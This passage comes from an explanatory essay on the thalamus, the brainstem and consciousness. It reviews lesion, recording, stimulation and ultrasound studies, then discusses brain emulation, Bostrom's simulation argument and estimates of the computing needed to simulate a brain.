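Evidence from human strokes is less consistent. In some people a single vessel, the artery of Percheron, supplies the middle of both halves of the thalamus. A blockage there often causes coma, but it can also damage the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem. In 2018 Hindman and colleagues reported that thalamic strokes which severely impair arousal extend into the brainstem, and that strokes confined to the thalamus have milder effects. Toker and Monti disagree, citing patients who fell into a coma although their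 midbrains looked undamaged on scans. Scans can miss small injuries, so Hindman's group may still be right about these patients.

But being awake is not the same as having experiences. Fuller's rats were awake after losing much of the thalamus, and Quinlan was awake for part of each day. These studies count against the idea that wakefulness depends mainly on the thalamus, but they leave open whether an animal without one experiences anything. In patients with disorders of consciousness, Lutkenhoff (2015) found that wasting of the thalamus was associated with a loss of wilful behaviour, while damage outside the thalamus was associated with a loss of arousal. This suggests that the thalamus does something for a person who is already awake, though wilful behaviour is an imperfect sign of experience. The finding does not fit the familiar compromise in which deep structures supply the state of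 consciousness and the cortex supplies its contents.

Injuries also silence tissue that they do not destroy, which makes any map of the damage hard to interpret. The mesocircuit hypothesis, which the neurologist Nicholas Schiff proposed and Toker and Monti largely support, describes how this might happen:

1. A widespread injury cuts many of the connections of neurons in the central thalamus, which are especially exposed because they connect with so much of the cortex.
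2. The thalamus then excites the frontal cortex and the striatum less.
3. Cells in the striatum, which need strong input to fire, fall silent and stop inhibiting the globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia.
4. The globus pallidus becomes more active and inhibits the thalamus further.

The hypothesis would explain why zolpidem, a sleeping pill, occasionally makes such patients more responsive. The drug is thought to inhibit the globus pallidus, which would break the cycle, and scans of patients who respond to it show activity returning to prefrontal cortex that had survived the injury but stopped working. A patient with severe thalamic damage may therefore also have an inactive cortex, and either could be the reason experience is lost.

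### Brainstem injuries that cause coma

A much smaller injury to the brainstem can cause coma. In 2003 Josef Parvizi and Antonio Damasio compared scans of 47 patients with brainstem strokes, nine of whom had been in a coma. In those nine, the damage was towards the back of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem, and sometimes reached the midbrain. It was usually on both sides. The other 38 had damage elsewhere in the brainstem or only a very small injury to one side of this region.

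In 2016 David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. Ten of the 12, but only one of the 24, damaged a small area in the upper pons. In healthy people, activity in this area rises and falls with activity in two parts of the cortex, one in the insula and one in the anterior cingulate. Harvard Medical School's *How Do You Know You Know?* reports that the connection between these two cortical areas was disrupted in a separate group of patients with impaired consciousness.

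The samples are small, but Coppola cites a later study that supports the location. In that study, injuries to the cortex predicted loss of consciousness more strongly when the injured area was more connected with the back of the brainstem. The position of damage within the brainstem also matters. Damage to the front of the pons can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is almost completely paralysed but fully aware.

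This is strong evidence that part of the upper brainstem is necessary for the state of consciousness, at least in an adult soon after an injury. But coma removes sights, sounds, pains and thoughts together, so it doesn't show where any of these contents arise. To link a structure to a particular content, researchers need damage that removes that content and leaves others, as some injuries to the cortex do.

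Damage to the periaqueductal grey comes closer to doing this. Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite work in which injuries confined to it abolished emotional expression but left wakefulness intact, giving the animal an "affective blank stare". If the animal had also lost its feelings, this would support the claim that feeling arises in the brainstem. But it may have lost only the means of expressing them. A person with such an injury might be able to tell us which had happened, if they could still speak.

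### The claustrum

The claustrum is a thin sheet of neurons beneath the insula, connected to much of the cortex. Francis Crick and Christof Koch once suggested that it might bind separate sensations into a single conscious scene. Coppola describes a case that seemed to support them, in which strong electrical stimulation between the claustrum and the insula disrupted a patient's voluntary behaviour and left the patient with no memory of the episode. In a separate experiment, prolonged stimulation of the claustrum made five of eight cats inactive and less aware of their surroundings.

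However, Coppola also cites a patient who showed every sign of having experiences even though their claustrum had been completely destroyed. The two human cases need not conflict, because a strong current can disturb everything connected to the claustrum, whereas the rest of the brain can adapt to losing it. Together they suggest the claustrum is not necessary for experience. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that researchers now tend to regard it as a router of signals.

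### Coppola's verdict on a century of cases

Coppola reviewed more than 100 years of research on stimulation, damage and missing brain parts, and concluded that abnormalities anywhere in the brain can change experience, but only damage to the oldest regions seems to abolish it. The stimulation studies are consistent with this. In one collection of 1,537 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients, current readily changed what people experienced when applied to areas that serve a single sense or movement, but rarely did so when applied to the prefrontal cortex or to the inner surface towards the back of the brain. Stimulating deeper structures can produce extreme pleasure, as well as the depression and fear already mentioned.

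Coppola proposes that the structures beneath the cortex are enough for basic experiences such as pain and hunger, and that the cortex and cerebellum add to them. The pattern of functions lost after brain damage supports this less firmly than it might seem to, because the same pattern would appear if the brainstem only kept the rest of the brain running. The proposal rests mainly on evidence from children and animals without a cortex, and Coppola accepts that they might be reacting without feeling anything.

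Coppola's review also groups the thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem together as "subcortex", although damage to the thalamus and damage to the brainstem have different effects. Evidence that the subcortex produces experience may therefore not show that the thalamus does. Gamper's case, taken at face value, would mean that the thalamus is as dispensable for basic feeling as the cortex. Coppola admits that asking which region produces experience may be the wrong question, because a brain that develops without a region adapts to its absence, unlike one that loses the region suddenly.

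| Structure | Effect of loss | Best case | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | Severe disability, but emotional behaviour and some recognition of people can remain | Gamper's patient; the children Merker observed | The behaviour may be unconscious; no clean case in an adult human |
| Part of the cortex | Loss of particular contents or abilities | The child with almost no frontal lobes | The remaining cortex may be enough |
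| Thalamus | Wakefulness can survive; awareness may not | Quinlan, as described by Kinney and colleagues; Fuller's rats | Quinlan's cortex was damaged too; nobody knows what the rats experienced |
| Upper brainstem | Coma | The 12 coma-causing injuries that Fischer's group mapped | Shows that the state needs it, not where contents arise |
| Cerebellum | Poor coordination and often impaired thinking, but experience remains | Adults born without one | Other structures may have compensated |
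| Claustrum | No obvious loss of experience | The patient whose claustrum was destroyed | A single patient, whose brain may have adapted |

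## What recording from and stimulating the thalamus shows

An injury to the thalamus is permanent and often harms the tissue around it, whereas electrodes and ultrasound let researchers record from or disturb a small part of the thalamus in someone who is awake and can say what they see. They can therefore study whether the thalamus only sets a person's state of consciousness or also contributes to its particular contents. Suppose a picture flashes repeatedly on a screen, so faint that the viewer sees it only some of the time. The viewer stays awake throughout, so if thalamic activity differs between when the picture is seen and when it is missed, the thalamus probably does more than keep the brain awake.

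### A faint icon, noticed or missed

The most direct recordings of this kind come from Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*. Their five patients had thin electrodes deep in the brain as part of treatment for severe, persistent headaches. In the task, described in Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness*, an icon flashed on a screen, so faint that the patients noticed it only about half the time. They used eye movements to show whether they had noticed it. Meanwhile, the team recorded from the prefrontal cortex and from the intralaminar, medial and ventral groups of thalamic nuclei.

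Activity differed depending on whether the patient noticed the icon. The difference appeared earlier and was stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. Activity in the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex also became synchronized as the patient became aware of the icon. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Human intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei transiently gate conscious perception*, a slow rhythm of 2 to 8 cycles a second in the intralaminar and medial nuclei appeared to set the timing. Prefrontal activity strengthened and weakened with this rhythm, especially in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes.

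Fang and colleagues conclude that these nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*, they think the thalamus may start the process while the cortex elaborates the content.

Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, called the study one of the most extensive on the thalamus and consciousness, but told Scientific American that the task might have measured attention instead of experience. People can attend to an icon without consciously seeing it. The intralaminar nuclei help arouse the cortex, so a brief rise in alertness could also produce early activity in these nuclei and make the icon easier to detect.

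The timing is limited evidence because the only cortex compared with the thalamus was prefrontal. Signals from the eyes normally pass through the visual areas at the back of the brain first. If activity there had already begun to differ between seen and missed icons, the thalamus might have been responding to the visual cortex. Stockart and colleagues note that studies with implanted electrodes often undersample the occipital and parietal lobes, because doctors place the electrodes where the patient needs them. The result challenges theories in which experience begins in the prefrontal cortex, but says little about theories in which it begins further back.

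The ventral nuclei's weaker response to an icon is not surprising, because they deal mainly with movement and touch. A comparison with the lateral geniculate nucleus or the pulvinar, which are much more involved in vision, would have been more revealing. The study also compared noticing the icon with missing it, rather than seeing one thing with seeing another. A gate could open in the same way for a face and a house, so activity that only indicated the gate was open would not reveal which one the person saw.

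### Recordings before and after the stimulus

Griffiths, Zaehle and colleagues (2022), in *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex*, studied six patients with electrodes in the mediodorsal nucleus. An arrow appeared for 17 milliseconds before another image covered it, and the patients said which way it had pointed. In all six patients, a thalamic rhythm of 7 or 8 cycles a second tended to be at one point in its cycle before correct answers and at a different point before mistakes. This difference was present 300 to 600 milliseconds before the arrow appeared.

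This activity occurred before the arrow appeared, so it must have made the patient more likely to perceive whatever came next, rather than representing the arrow itself. That suggests an enabling role. Also, a correct answer does not always mean that the patient consciously saw the arrow, as blindsight shows.

In Griffiths and colleagues' recordings, the prefrontal cortex tended to lead the mediodorsal nucleus, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found. Both results may be right, because Griffiths and colleagues measured activity before the stimulus and Fang and colleagues measured it afterwards. The cortex might prepare the thalamus for an expected picture, and the thalamus might then influence the cortex once the picture appears. Griffiths and colleagues also found that the thalamic rhythm accounted for part, but not all, of the link between prefrontal activity and correct answers.

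Kronemer and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, recorded what they call a thalamic awareness potential in seven patients with implanted devices. These patients had to report what they saw, so some of the activity may have been connected with reporting rather than seeing. To reduce the risk of confusing the two, the team also ran separate brain scans in which they inferred from eye measurements whether people had seen a picture, without asking them. The thalamus was again more active for pictures that people perceived, as were the midbrain and parts of the visual cortex, so reporting cannot be the whole explanation for the thalamic activity. The scans are too slow to show which region responded first.

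Recordings from single neurons show more detail than the combined signals of thousands. In *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in patients who were awake during surgery to implant stimulating electrodes. A device on the palm vibrated so weakly that patients felt it about half the time. Patients waited at least half a second for a cue before saying whether they had felt it. This delay separated the neurons' response to the vibration from activity related to answering.

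The team could compare felt and missed vibrations in 35 neurons. Eight of them fired differently in the two cases. The difference appeared on average 160 milliseconds after the vibration began and lasted about 100 milliseconds. Four of the eight neurons were in the thalamus and four in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure beneath it that belongs to the basal ganglia. Six of the eight fired more when the patient missed the vibration. Pereira and colleagues suggest that neurons in the subthalamic nucleus raise the threshold a signal must pass to become conscious, perhaps without representing the content itself.

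Four thalamic neurons are too few to support much of a conclusion. The journal's reviewers raised this concern about *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, and pointed out that speaking an answer also involves movement. Still, the four neurons came from the part of the thalamus that includes the ventral nuclei, where Fang and colleagues found weaker effects. Some ventral nuclei carry signals about touch, so which nuclei respond may depend on what the person is perceiving. If further recordings confirm this, that would be a reason to think the thalamus contributes to particular contents of consciousness.

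In recordings like these, experience is hard to separate from the events that lead up to it. Stockart and colleagues observe that researchers have worked harder to exclude activity that follows experience, such as preparing a report, than activity that precedes it. Finding earlier signals does not solve this problem, because the earliest signals are the most likely to precede experience.

### Ultrasound in healthy volunteers

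Researchers have to change thalamic activity to find out whether it affects perception. Focused ultrasound can reach the thalamus without also affecting the cortex above it, which magnetic stimulation from outside the head cannot do. A device sends sound waves through the skull so that they converge on a target a few millimetres across, where the vibration alters the activity of neurons. The ultrasound can excite or suppress neurons, but Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, warn that results vary too much between studies to predict reliably which effect a given setting will have.

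Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound*, aimed it at four parts of the thalamus while healthy people looked at pictures that were hard to see. They wanted to know whether any change came from better perception or from a greater willingness to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing hits, when someone correctly says a target is there, with false alarms, when they say so wrongly. Sensitivity is

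d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stimulation | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| More willing to say yes | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Better at telling the difference | 84% | 31% | 1.5 |

Ultrasound aimed at the ventral anterior part of the thalamus made people more sensitive in recognising objects when the sound was on for 70% of each train of pulses, but not when it was on for 5%. The size of the improvement varied with the mix of core and matrix cells in the target area. Jang and colleagues attribute the improvement to matrix cells, which are plentiful there. This would fit the proposal by Whyte and colleagues that these cells set the threshold for noticing a stimulus.

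The other effects were less selective. *Neuromodulation effects of low-intensity transcranial focused ultrasound in human*, a review of such experiments, notes that the 70% setting made people worse at sorting objects into categories wherever in the thalamus it was aimed, while the 5% setting shifted their bias in answering. An effect that appears at every target might have little to do with the thalamus. For example, ultrasound can produce audible sounds, which might distract people. The improvement in sensitivity depended on the target, so it is harder to explain this way. But it shows that people could use more of the information in the picture, not necessarily that they experienced the picture more clearly.

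*Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (Hopkins, Cain and colleagues, 2026) compared two neighbouring parts of the thalamus. On separate days, 27 volunteers received ultrasound to the central thalamus (which includes the intralaminar nuclei), ultrasound to the pulvinar, or a sham treatment. The team chose ultrasound settings they expected to suppress activity. Before and after each session, the volunteers did two tests. In one, a monotonous ten-minute task, they pressed a button whenever a counter appeared. In the other, they had to detect targets on either side of a screen after a cue that was usually in the right place.

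After ultrasound to the central thalamus, people responded about 9 milliseconds more slowly in the monotonous task than after sham ultrasound, and their odds of a lapse in attention rose by 64%. They also detected fewer targets on both sides of the screen. The odds of detecting a target fell by 27%, so someone who would otherwise have spotted 80% of them would have spotted about 75%. Ultrasound to the pulvinar did not affect the monotonous task. It mainly affected responses to the side of the screen opposite the treated half of the brain, where people missed more targets in the expected place and responded more slowly to targets in an unexpected place.

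The central thalamus therefore seems to affect alertness in general, while the pulvinar affects how people deal with part of a scene. If the thalamus only sets the state of consciousness, the first effect is easy to explain, but the second is harder, because a person is unlikely to be more awake on one side than the other. However, the experiment measured responses, and a person can pay less attention to one side while still experiencing the objects there.

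Doctors can ask patients what they feel while stimulating the thalamus with a current. *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation* reports that stimulating the middle of the human thalamus changes conscious experience. It also reports that signals from some other parts of the brain to the mid-thalamus were stronger than signals in the opposite direction. Ward might see this as evidence that the cortex delivers its results to the mid-thalamus. But the change in experience could have arisen in the cortex, as with other deep stimulation.

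### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues reported rousing anaesthetised macaques by stimulating the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved while the current was on, and lapsed back into anaesthesia after it stopped. Fifty pulses a second worked better than much slower or faster rates, and the effect depended on the exact position of the electrode. Activity in the frontal and parietal cortex also came to resemble that of an awake animal, particularly in the deep layers, which exchange signals with the thalamus.

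The experiment is strong evidence that thalamic activity can restore the waking state, although nobody can be sure what the monkeys experienced. It also comes closest to supporting the argument for the cortex, which requires that something simple could replace the thalamus. A steady train of pulses carries no information about the animal's surroundings, yet it brought back much of what anaesthesia had taken away. But the pulses went to one small area, and the rest of the thalamus was still there to pass signals between cortical areas and make them compete. The experiment therefore shows that a simple signal can turn these functions back on, but not that a brain simulation could replace the thalamus with a pacemaker.

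Stimulation can also disrupt consciousness. Hopkins and colleagues cite work in awake monkeys in which current to the central thalamus either made the animals more alert or caused lapses in consciousness, depending on the settings. This suggests that the central thalamus acts more like a control than a passive relay, though it could still enable consciousness without producing it.

### Stimulating patients after brain injury

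Stimulating the central thalamus can wake a monkey, and it might also help patients whose injuries have left them with little awareness. In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues described a 38-year-old man who had been minimally conscious, showing only slight and inconsistent signs of awareness, for six years after a head injury. Surgeons placed electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides. For six months the team alternated periods with the current on and off, without telling the people assessing him which was which. When the current was on, he was more responsive, controlled his limbs better and could eat by mouth.

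Other patients have gained much less. Takamitsu Yamamoto's group in Japan treated 21 people in a vegetative state, nearly all of them with electrodes in the thalamus. Eight became able to obey spoken commands, but seven of them remained bedridden, and the other 13 patients did not emerge from the vegetative state. Because treatment began within months of the injury, some of the eight might have recovered without it. In *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness*, a review of treatments for such patients, van der Lande, Casas-Torremocha and colleagues (2024) judge deep brain stimulation only partly effective. Stimulation may improve a patient's brain activity without changing their behaviour.

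The same doubt about natural recovery applies to ultrasound. In *Ultrasonic Deep Brain Neuromodulation in Acute Disorders of Consciousness*, 11 patients with recent injuries received it to the central thalamus and were more responsive over the following week than before. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much they would have improved without treatment.

The treatment may fail because a patient has lost the cortical neurons that the thalamus would normally activate, or the connections between them, so failures do not show that the thalamus is unimportant. Successes do not show where experience arises, because the treatment could work by reviving either the cortex or the loops that connect it with the thalamus. Schiff's patient is the better evidence because his condition changed with the current, but he had been minimally conscious before the operation, so the treatment strengthened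 abilities he already had to some degree.

### Which nuclei change when consciousness is lost

In *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans*, Szocs, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used brain scans to compare the functional connectivity of seven groups of thalamic nuclei. Functional connectivity is the extent to which activity in two regions rises and falls together. When 16 healthy volunteers received the anaesthetic propofol until they stopped responding to speech, the pulvinar's connectivity changed most. In 22 patients with disorders of consciousness, the largest difference from healthy people was instead in a lower part of the ventral nuclei.

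This suggests there is more than one way to lose consciousness. But 13 of the 22 patients had been diagnosed as minimally conscious, and seven of those 13 produced the expected brain activity when the researchers asked them to imagine playing tennis or walking around a familiar place. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore reflect brain injury rather than loss of consciousness. The team excluded patients with visible damage to the thalamus, so loss of thalamic tissue is unlikely to explain the result. The thalamus may have been intact but receiving abnormal signals from an injured cortex.

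*Thalamus and consciousness* gathered 346 findings from 167 articles. Of these findings, 284 supported a link between a particular thalamic nucleus or group of nuclei and consciousness, arousal or wakefulness. The intralaminar group had the most support, followed by the mediodorsal and ventral groups. Within the intralaminar group, the centromedian-parafascicular complex, which lies towards the rear, had the most support.

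The ranking multiplies the proportion of positive findings by the natural logarithm of the total number of findings, which favours nuclei that researchers have studied often. A nucleus with 9 positive findings out of 10 would score 0.9 × ln(10) = 2.07, while one with 60 out of 100 would score 0.6 × ln(100) = 2.76, despite its much lower proportion. The reviewers say that the intralaminar nuclei also had proportionally more support than the others. But most of the evidence came from anaesthesia, brain damage or stimulation, and the case for the centromedian-parafascicular complex mainly concerns the level of consciousness. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a nucleus contributes to the contents of consciousness.

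Sleep lets researchers compare states of consciousness without drugs or injuries. Neuroscience News reports that a team at LMU Munich recorded from electrodes in the thalamus of people with epilepsy and found a rhythm of 20 to 45 cycles a second. It occurred when they were awake and in REM sleep, when dreams are common, but not in non-REM sleep. The rhythm therefore tracks something other than wakefulness, plausibly consciousness. People sometimes dream in non-REM sleep too, so researchers could test this more strictly by waking them from it, asking whether they had been dreaming, and checking whether the rhythm was present during the dreams they reported.

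The methods differ in why each leaves room for the view that the thalamus is only an enabling condition:

| Method | What it can show | What a defender of the cortex can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Recording from awake people | When thalamic activity begins to differ between seen and missed stimuli | The activity prepares the cortex for the experience or follows from it |
| Stimulating awake people | That changing thalamic activity changes perception | The change takes effect in the cortex |
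| Rousing anaesthetised animals | That thalamic activity can restore the waking state | Restoring a television's power would also bring back the picture |
| Scanning unconscious people | Which nuclei change their communication with the cortex | The drug or injury may have disrupted the cortex first |

### The test that Freeman and Michel propose

Daniel Freeman and Matthias Michel, who wrote the ultrasound paper with two colleagues, expect different answers. Michel favours the cortex. Freeman, in *The Tantalizing Possibility Of Locating Consciousness In The Brain*, favours the upper brainstem and hypothalamus, and suggests that a few basic feelings could combine to produce the richness of thought. Thirty kinds of feeling with eight levels each would allow 8³⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁷, but this does not explain how 30 quantities could represent the position of every object in a street.

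Freeman and colleagues use pain to explain why stimulation has not settled the matter. Suppose pain arises in the anterior cingulate cortex, in the periaqueductal grey of the midbrain, or only when both are active. The two regions excite each other, so stimulating one also activates the other, and the person could feel pain in all three cases. Ultrasound might get round this because it can reach both regions and might be able to excite one while suppressing the other. If it worked perfectly, the three possibilities would predict different results:

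| Where pain arises | Excite midbrain, suppress cortex | Excite cortex, suppress midbrain |
|---|---|---|
| Midbrain site | Pain | No pain |
| Cortical site | No pain | Pain |
| Both together | No pain | No pain |

Researchers could apply the same logic to a thalamic nucleus and the area of cortex it communicates with. This would come closer than any experiment so far to distinguishing a constitutive part from a structure that only influences one, but ultrasound is not yet good enough for it. Sound at 500,000 cycles a second has a wavelength of about 3 millimetres in the brain, which sets a rough lower limit on the size of the target. The zone it affects can be tens of millimetres long. One study found that ultrasound to the visual cortex made people see light, but a later one found that it did not. If ultrasound failed to cause pain, the most likely explanation might be that it was too weak.

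Freeman and colleagues also want to use ultrasound to produce something like blindsight in healthy people. They would suppress the prefrontal cortex on both sides and compare two tasks. In one, people say whether a faint target appeared. In the other, they choose which of two intervals it appeared in. Signal detection theory predicts that sensitivity should be √2, or about 1.4, times higher when they choose between intervals. In blindsight the gap is wider, and patients may also be unable to tell when they are right. One patient, G.Y., answered 75% of trials correctly in one experiment but could not place bets that reflected his accuracy.

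If suppressing the prefrontal cortex had these effects, it would support theories that give that region a role in experience. The same tasks would improve research on the thalamus. Jang and Hopkins showed that thalamic ultrasound changes how well people perform, but a person who performs worse may simply have less information to work with. A result in which people still chose correctly but said they no longer saw the target would be much more informative.

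According to MIT News' *This new tool could tell us how consciousness works*, Freeman and Michel plan to start with the visual cortex and then move to the frontal areas, so an answer about the deeper structures may take longer. Ultrasound might eventually test whether stimulating the structures beneath the cortex can bring back pain after cortical damage, a result that Michel says would astonish him. Even that result would show only that the damaged area was unnecessary for pain, unless the researchers also stopped the signal from reaching the rest of the cortex.

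## What a brain simulation would have to include

The evidence from injuries, recordings and stimulation leaves a real chance that human experience needs more than the neurons of the cortex. If it does, whether a simulated brain could be conscious depends on what else experience needs.

### More neurons, more chemistry or a physical field

If theories of thalamocortical loops are right, a simulation of the cortex would also have to include the thalamus. That could simply mean simulating more neurons. Cells in the thalamus and brainstem fire, release transmitters and respond to one another much as cortical neurons do, so a programmer who can simulate the cortex can use the same methods for them.

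A simulation might also have to include glia, which are cells that support neurons and influence their signals, and neuromodulators such as acetylcholine, which change how whole populations of neurons respond. These might well matter to experience, since the layer 5 cells in Suzuki and Larkum's mice relied partly on acetylcholine to combine their inputs. But a program can track the concentration of a chemical and apply a rule for its effects, so including them would take more computing power and data but wouldn't raise a problem of principle.

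A programmer simulating a brain has to be able to stop adding detail at some level. The *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap, which Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 for the Future of Humanity Institute, calls this condition scale separation. A program can imitate an old computer by copying what happens to its bits, because the exact voltages in its circuits make no difference to the result. Turbulence in a fluid lacks this separation, because nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. The roadmap concedes that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles turbulence at every level.

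Finally, experience could depend on a physical property such as an electromagnetic field. If fields matter only because they affect when neurons fire, a program could include that effect. But if experience is the field, as Ward and Guevara claim, calculating it would not be enough, just as calculating a magnet's field does not attract iron. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith draws a general distinction between representing a process and realising it. He thinks large-scale electrical oscillations are probably part of the basis of experience, and argues that a computer does not reproduce them by writing their values to memory.

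Only this last possibility would cast doubt on the principle that a simulated brain could be conscious. Even then, the doubt would apply only to software, since a device built to generate the right field might still have experiences. Discovering that experience needs the thalamus would not cast doubt on the principle.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Such a discovery could still matter if it made simulated minds much more expensive, because one well-known argument depends on their being cheap. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom starts from two premises. One is substrate independence, together with the assumption that copying the brain's processing at about the level of individual synapses is detailed enough. The other is that a technologically mature civilisation could run a vast number of "ancestor-simulations", which recreate the minds of everyone in its past.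 He concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach that stage.
2. Almost none of those that reach it run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting people. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that go on to run such simulations, and N the average number of histories each of them runs. If every history contains about as many people as the original, the simulated fraction of all people is

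pN / (pN + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, but each runs a million. Then pN is 1,000, and 99.9% of people are simulated. The simulated fraction is low only if p is tiny, as the first two statements imply, or N is small. Bostrom does not claim to know which of the three statements is true.

Bostrom bases his case for a large N on estimates of computing power. Scaling up from a well-understood circuit in the retina gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second for one brain, while counting synapses and their firing gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. For all of human history, he multiplies by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and reports a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The correct total is between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷, but the error doesn't affect his argument. He expects a computer with the mass of a planet to perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could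 do all the operations for human history in at most 15 millionths of a second.

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a computer that perfectly simulates every neuron and glial cell in a brain, along with other activity such as blood flow. For simplicity, he assumes that only the neurons need simulating, but adds, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, that "everything I say will apply without that assumption". Even the neuron-only simulation includes the thalamus and brainstem as well as the cortex. Chalmers is right that glia and blood flow make no difference to his argument, because they only add to the list of things to simulate. He cannot deal with the field theory by adding the field to that list, because the theory's supporters deny that simulating the field would produce one.

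### What the extra regions would cost

The simplest estimate of a brain's computing needs multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and by the firing rate. The result is the number of signals that cross synapses each second. In the most basic model that Carlsmith (2020) considers in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, each signal costs one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving cell. The comparison below also assumes the following:

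- **Firing rate.** Every neuron fires once a second on average. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1. Many older estimates used 100, but the brain could not afford it. A study of the cortex's energy use calculated that even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.
- **Cortex.** It has 164 trillion synapses, or about 10,000 per neuron. The figure comes from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.
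- **Thalamus, brainstem and basal ganglia.** Together with the other small structures, they have a billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, which is probably generous.
- **Cerebellum.** It has 5.4 trillion synapses, the number in a human-scale simulation that Yamazaki's group ran in Japan. That is fewer than 100 per neuron.
- **Firing decisions.** Working out whether a neuron fires costs nothing.

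| What is simulated | Neurons | Synapses | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex alone | 16 billion | 164 trillion | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cortex, thalamus, brainstem and basal ganglia | 17 billion | 174 trillion | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Whole brain, with cerebellum | 86 billion | 179 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Thalamic site of one million neurons | 1 million | 10 billion | 10¹⁰ |

Adding the thalamus and brainstem to the cortex increases the computation needed for a simulation by about 6%. If their neurons fired ten times as often as cortical ones, the increase would be about 60%. Neither increase is nearly large enough to affect Bostrom's argument, because his own estimates for one brain differ by a factor of a thousand.

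The cerebellum seems to need little computation in the table because the table counts no operations for deciding whether a neuron fires. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even the simplest spiking model needs 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond. At the lower figure, updating the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the whole brain needs a little over twice as many operations as the cortex. The thalamus and brainstem still add only about 6%.

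### What extra detail would cost

Simulating the processing inside each neuron could take much more computation. In Carlsmith's toy example, a cell with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 operations to add them up and decide whether to fire. If the cell has ten dendritic branches, each of which processes 100 inputs before passing on a result, the total is 1,120, only 11% more. But Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 work Carlsmith discusses, needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to predict the output of one realistic cortical neuron. Running that network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Running one for every neuron in the cortex would take 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly two million times the estimate in the table.

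The neuron in question was a layer 5 pyramidal cell, the type on which dendritic integration theory is based. If that theory is right, a simulation that treats each neuron as a single point omits the link between dendrite and cell body that the theory ties to consciousness. Including the link need not take much computation, though. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron are often thought enough to capture how its dendrites and cell body interact. Carlsmith also suspects that a smaller network could have been enough in Beniaguev's study, which aimed to predict the cell's voltage and spikes very precisely.

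Nobody has measured how much computation glia would add to a brain simulation. The human brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, so if each took as much computation to simulate as a neuron, the total would double. AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* finds little reason to suspect that glia exchange information at a high rate. If glia computed much more than neurons, they should probably use at least as much energy. If they could do comparable work with far less energy, they should take up most of the brain's volume, which they don't appear to do. Multiplying the computation by 100 to account for glia is therefore pessimistic.

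The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap lists 11 levels of emulation, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the workshop it was based on, most participants expected the level of detail needed to lie between level 4, a network of spiking neurons, and level 6, which includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two thought that an early emulation might need parts of level 8 or 9, which cover the states and positions of protein complexes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the roadmap's estimates for levels 4, 5 and 6 as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith quotes 10²⁷ for the states of protein complexes and 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules.

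These estimates cover what a brain does and leave out subjective experience. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match human performance at tasks, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. His method counts a process inside a cell only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others. The roadmap lists producing subjective experience as a separate criterion of success but does not examine it. A chemical that carries little information would take little computing to simulate but could still be indispensable to experience.

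### When Bostrom's premise would fail

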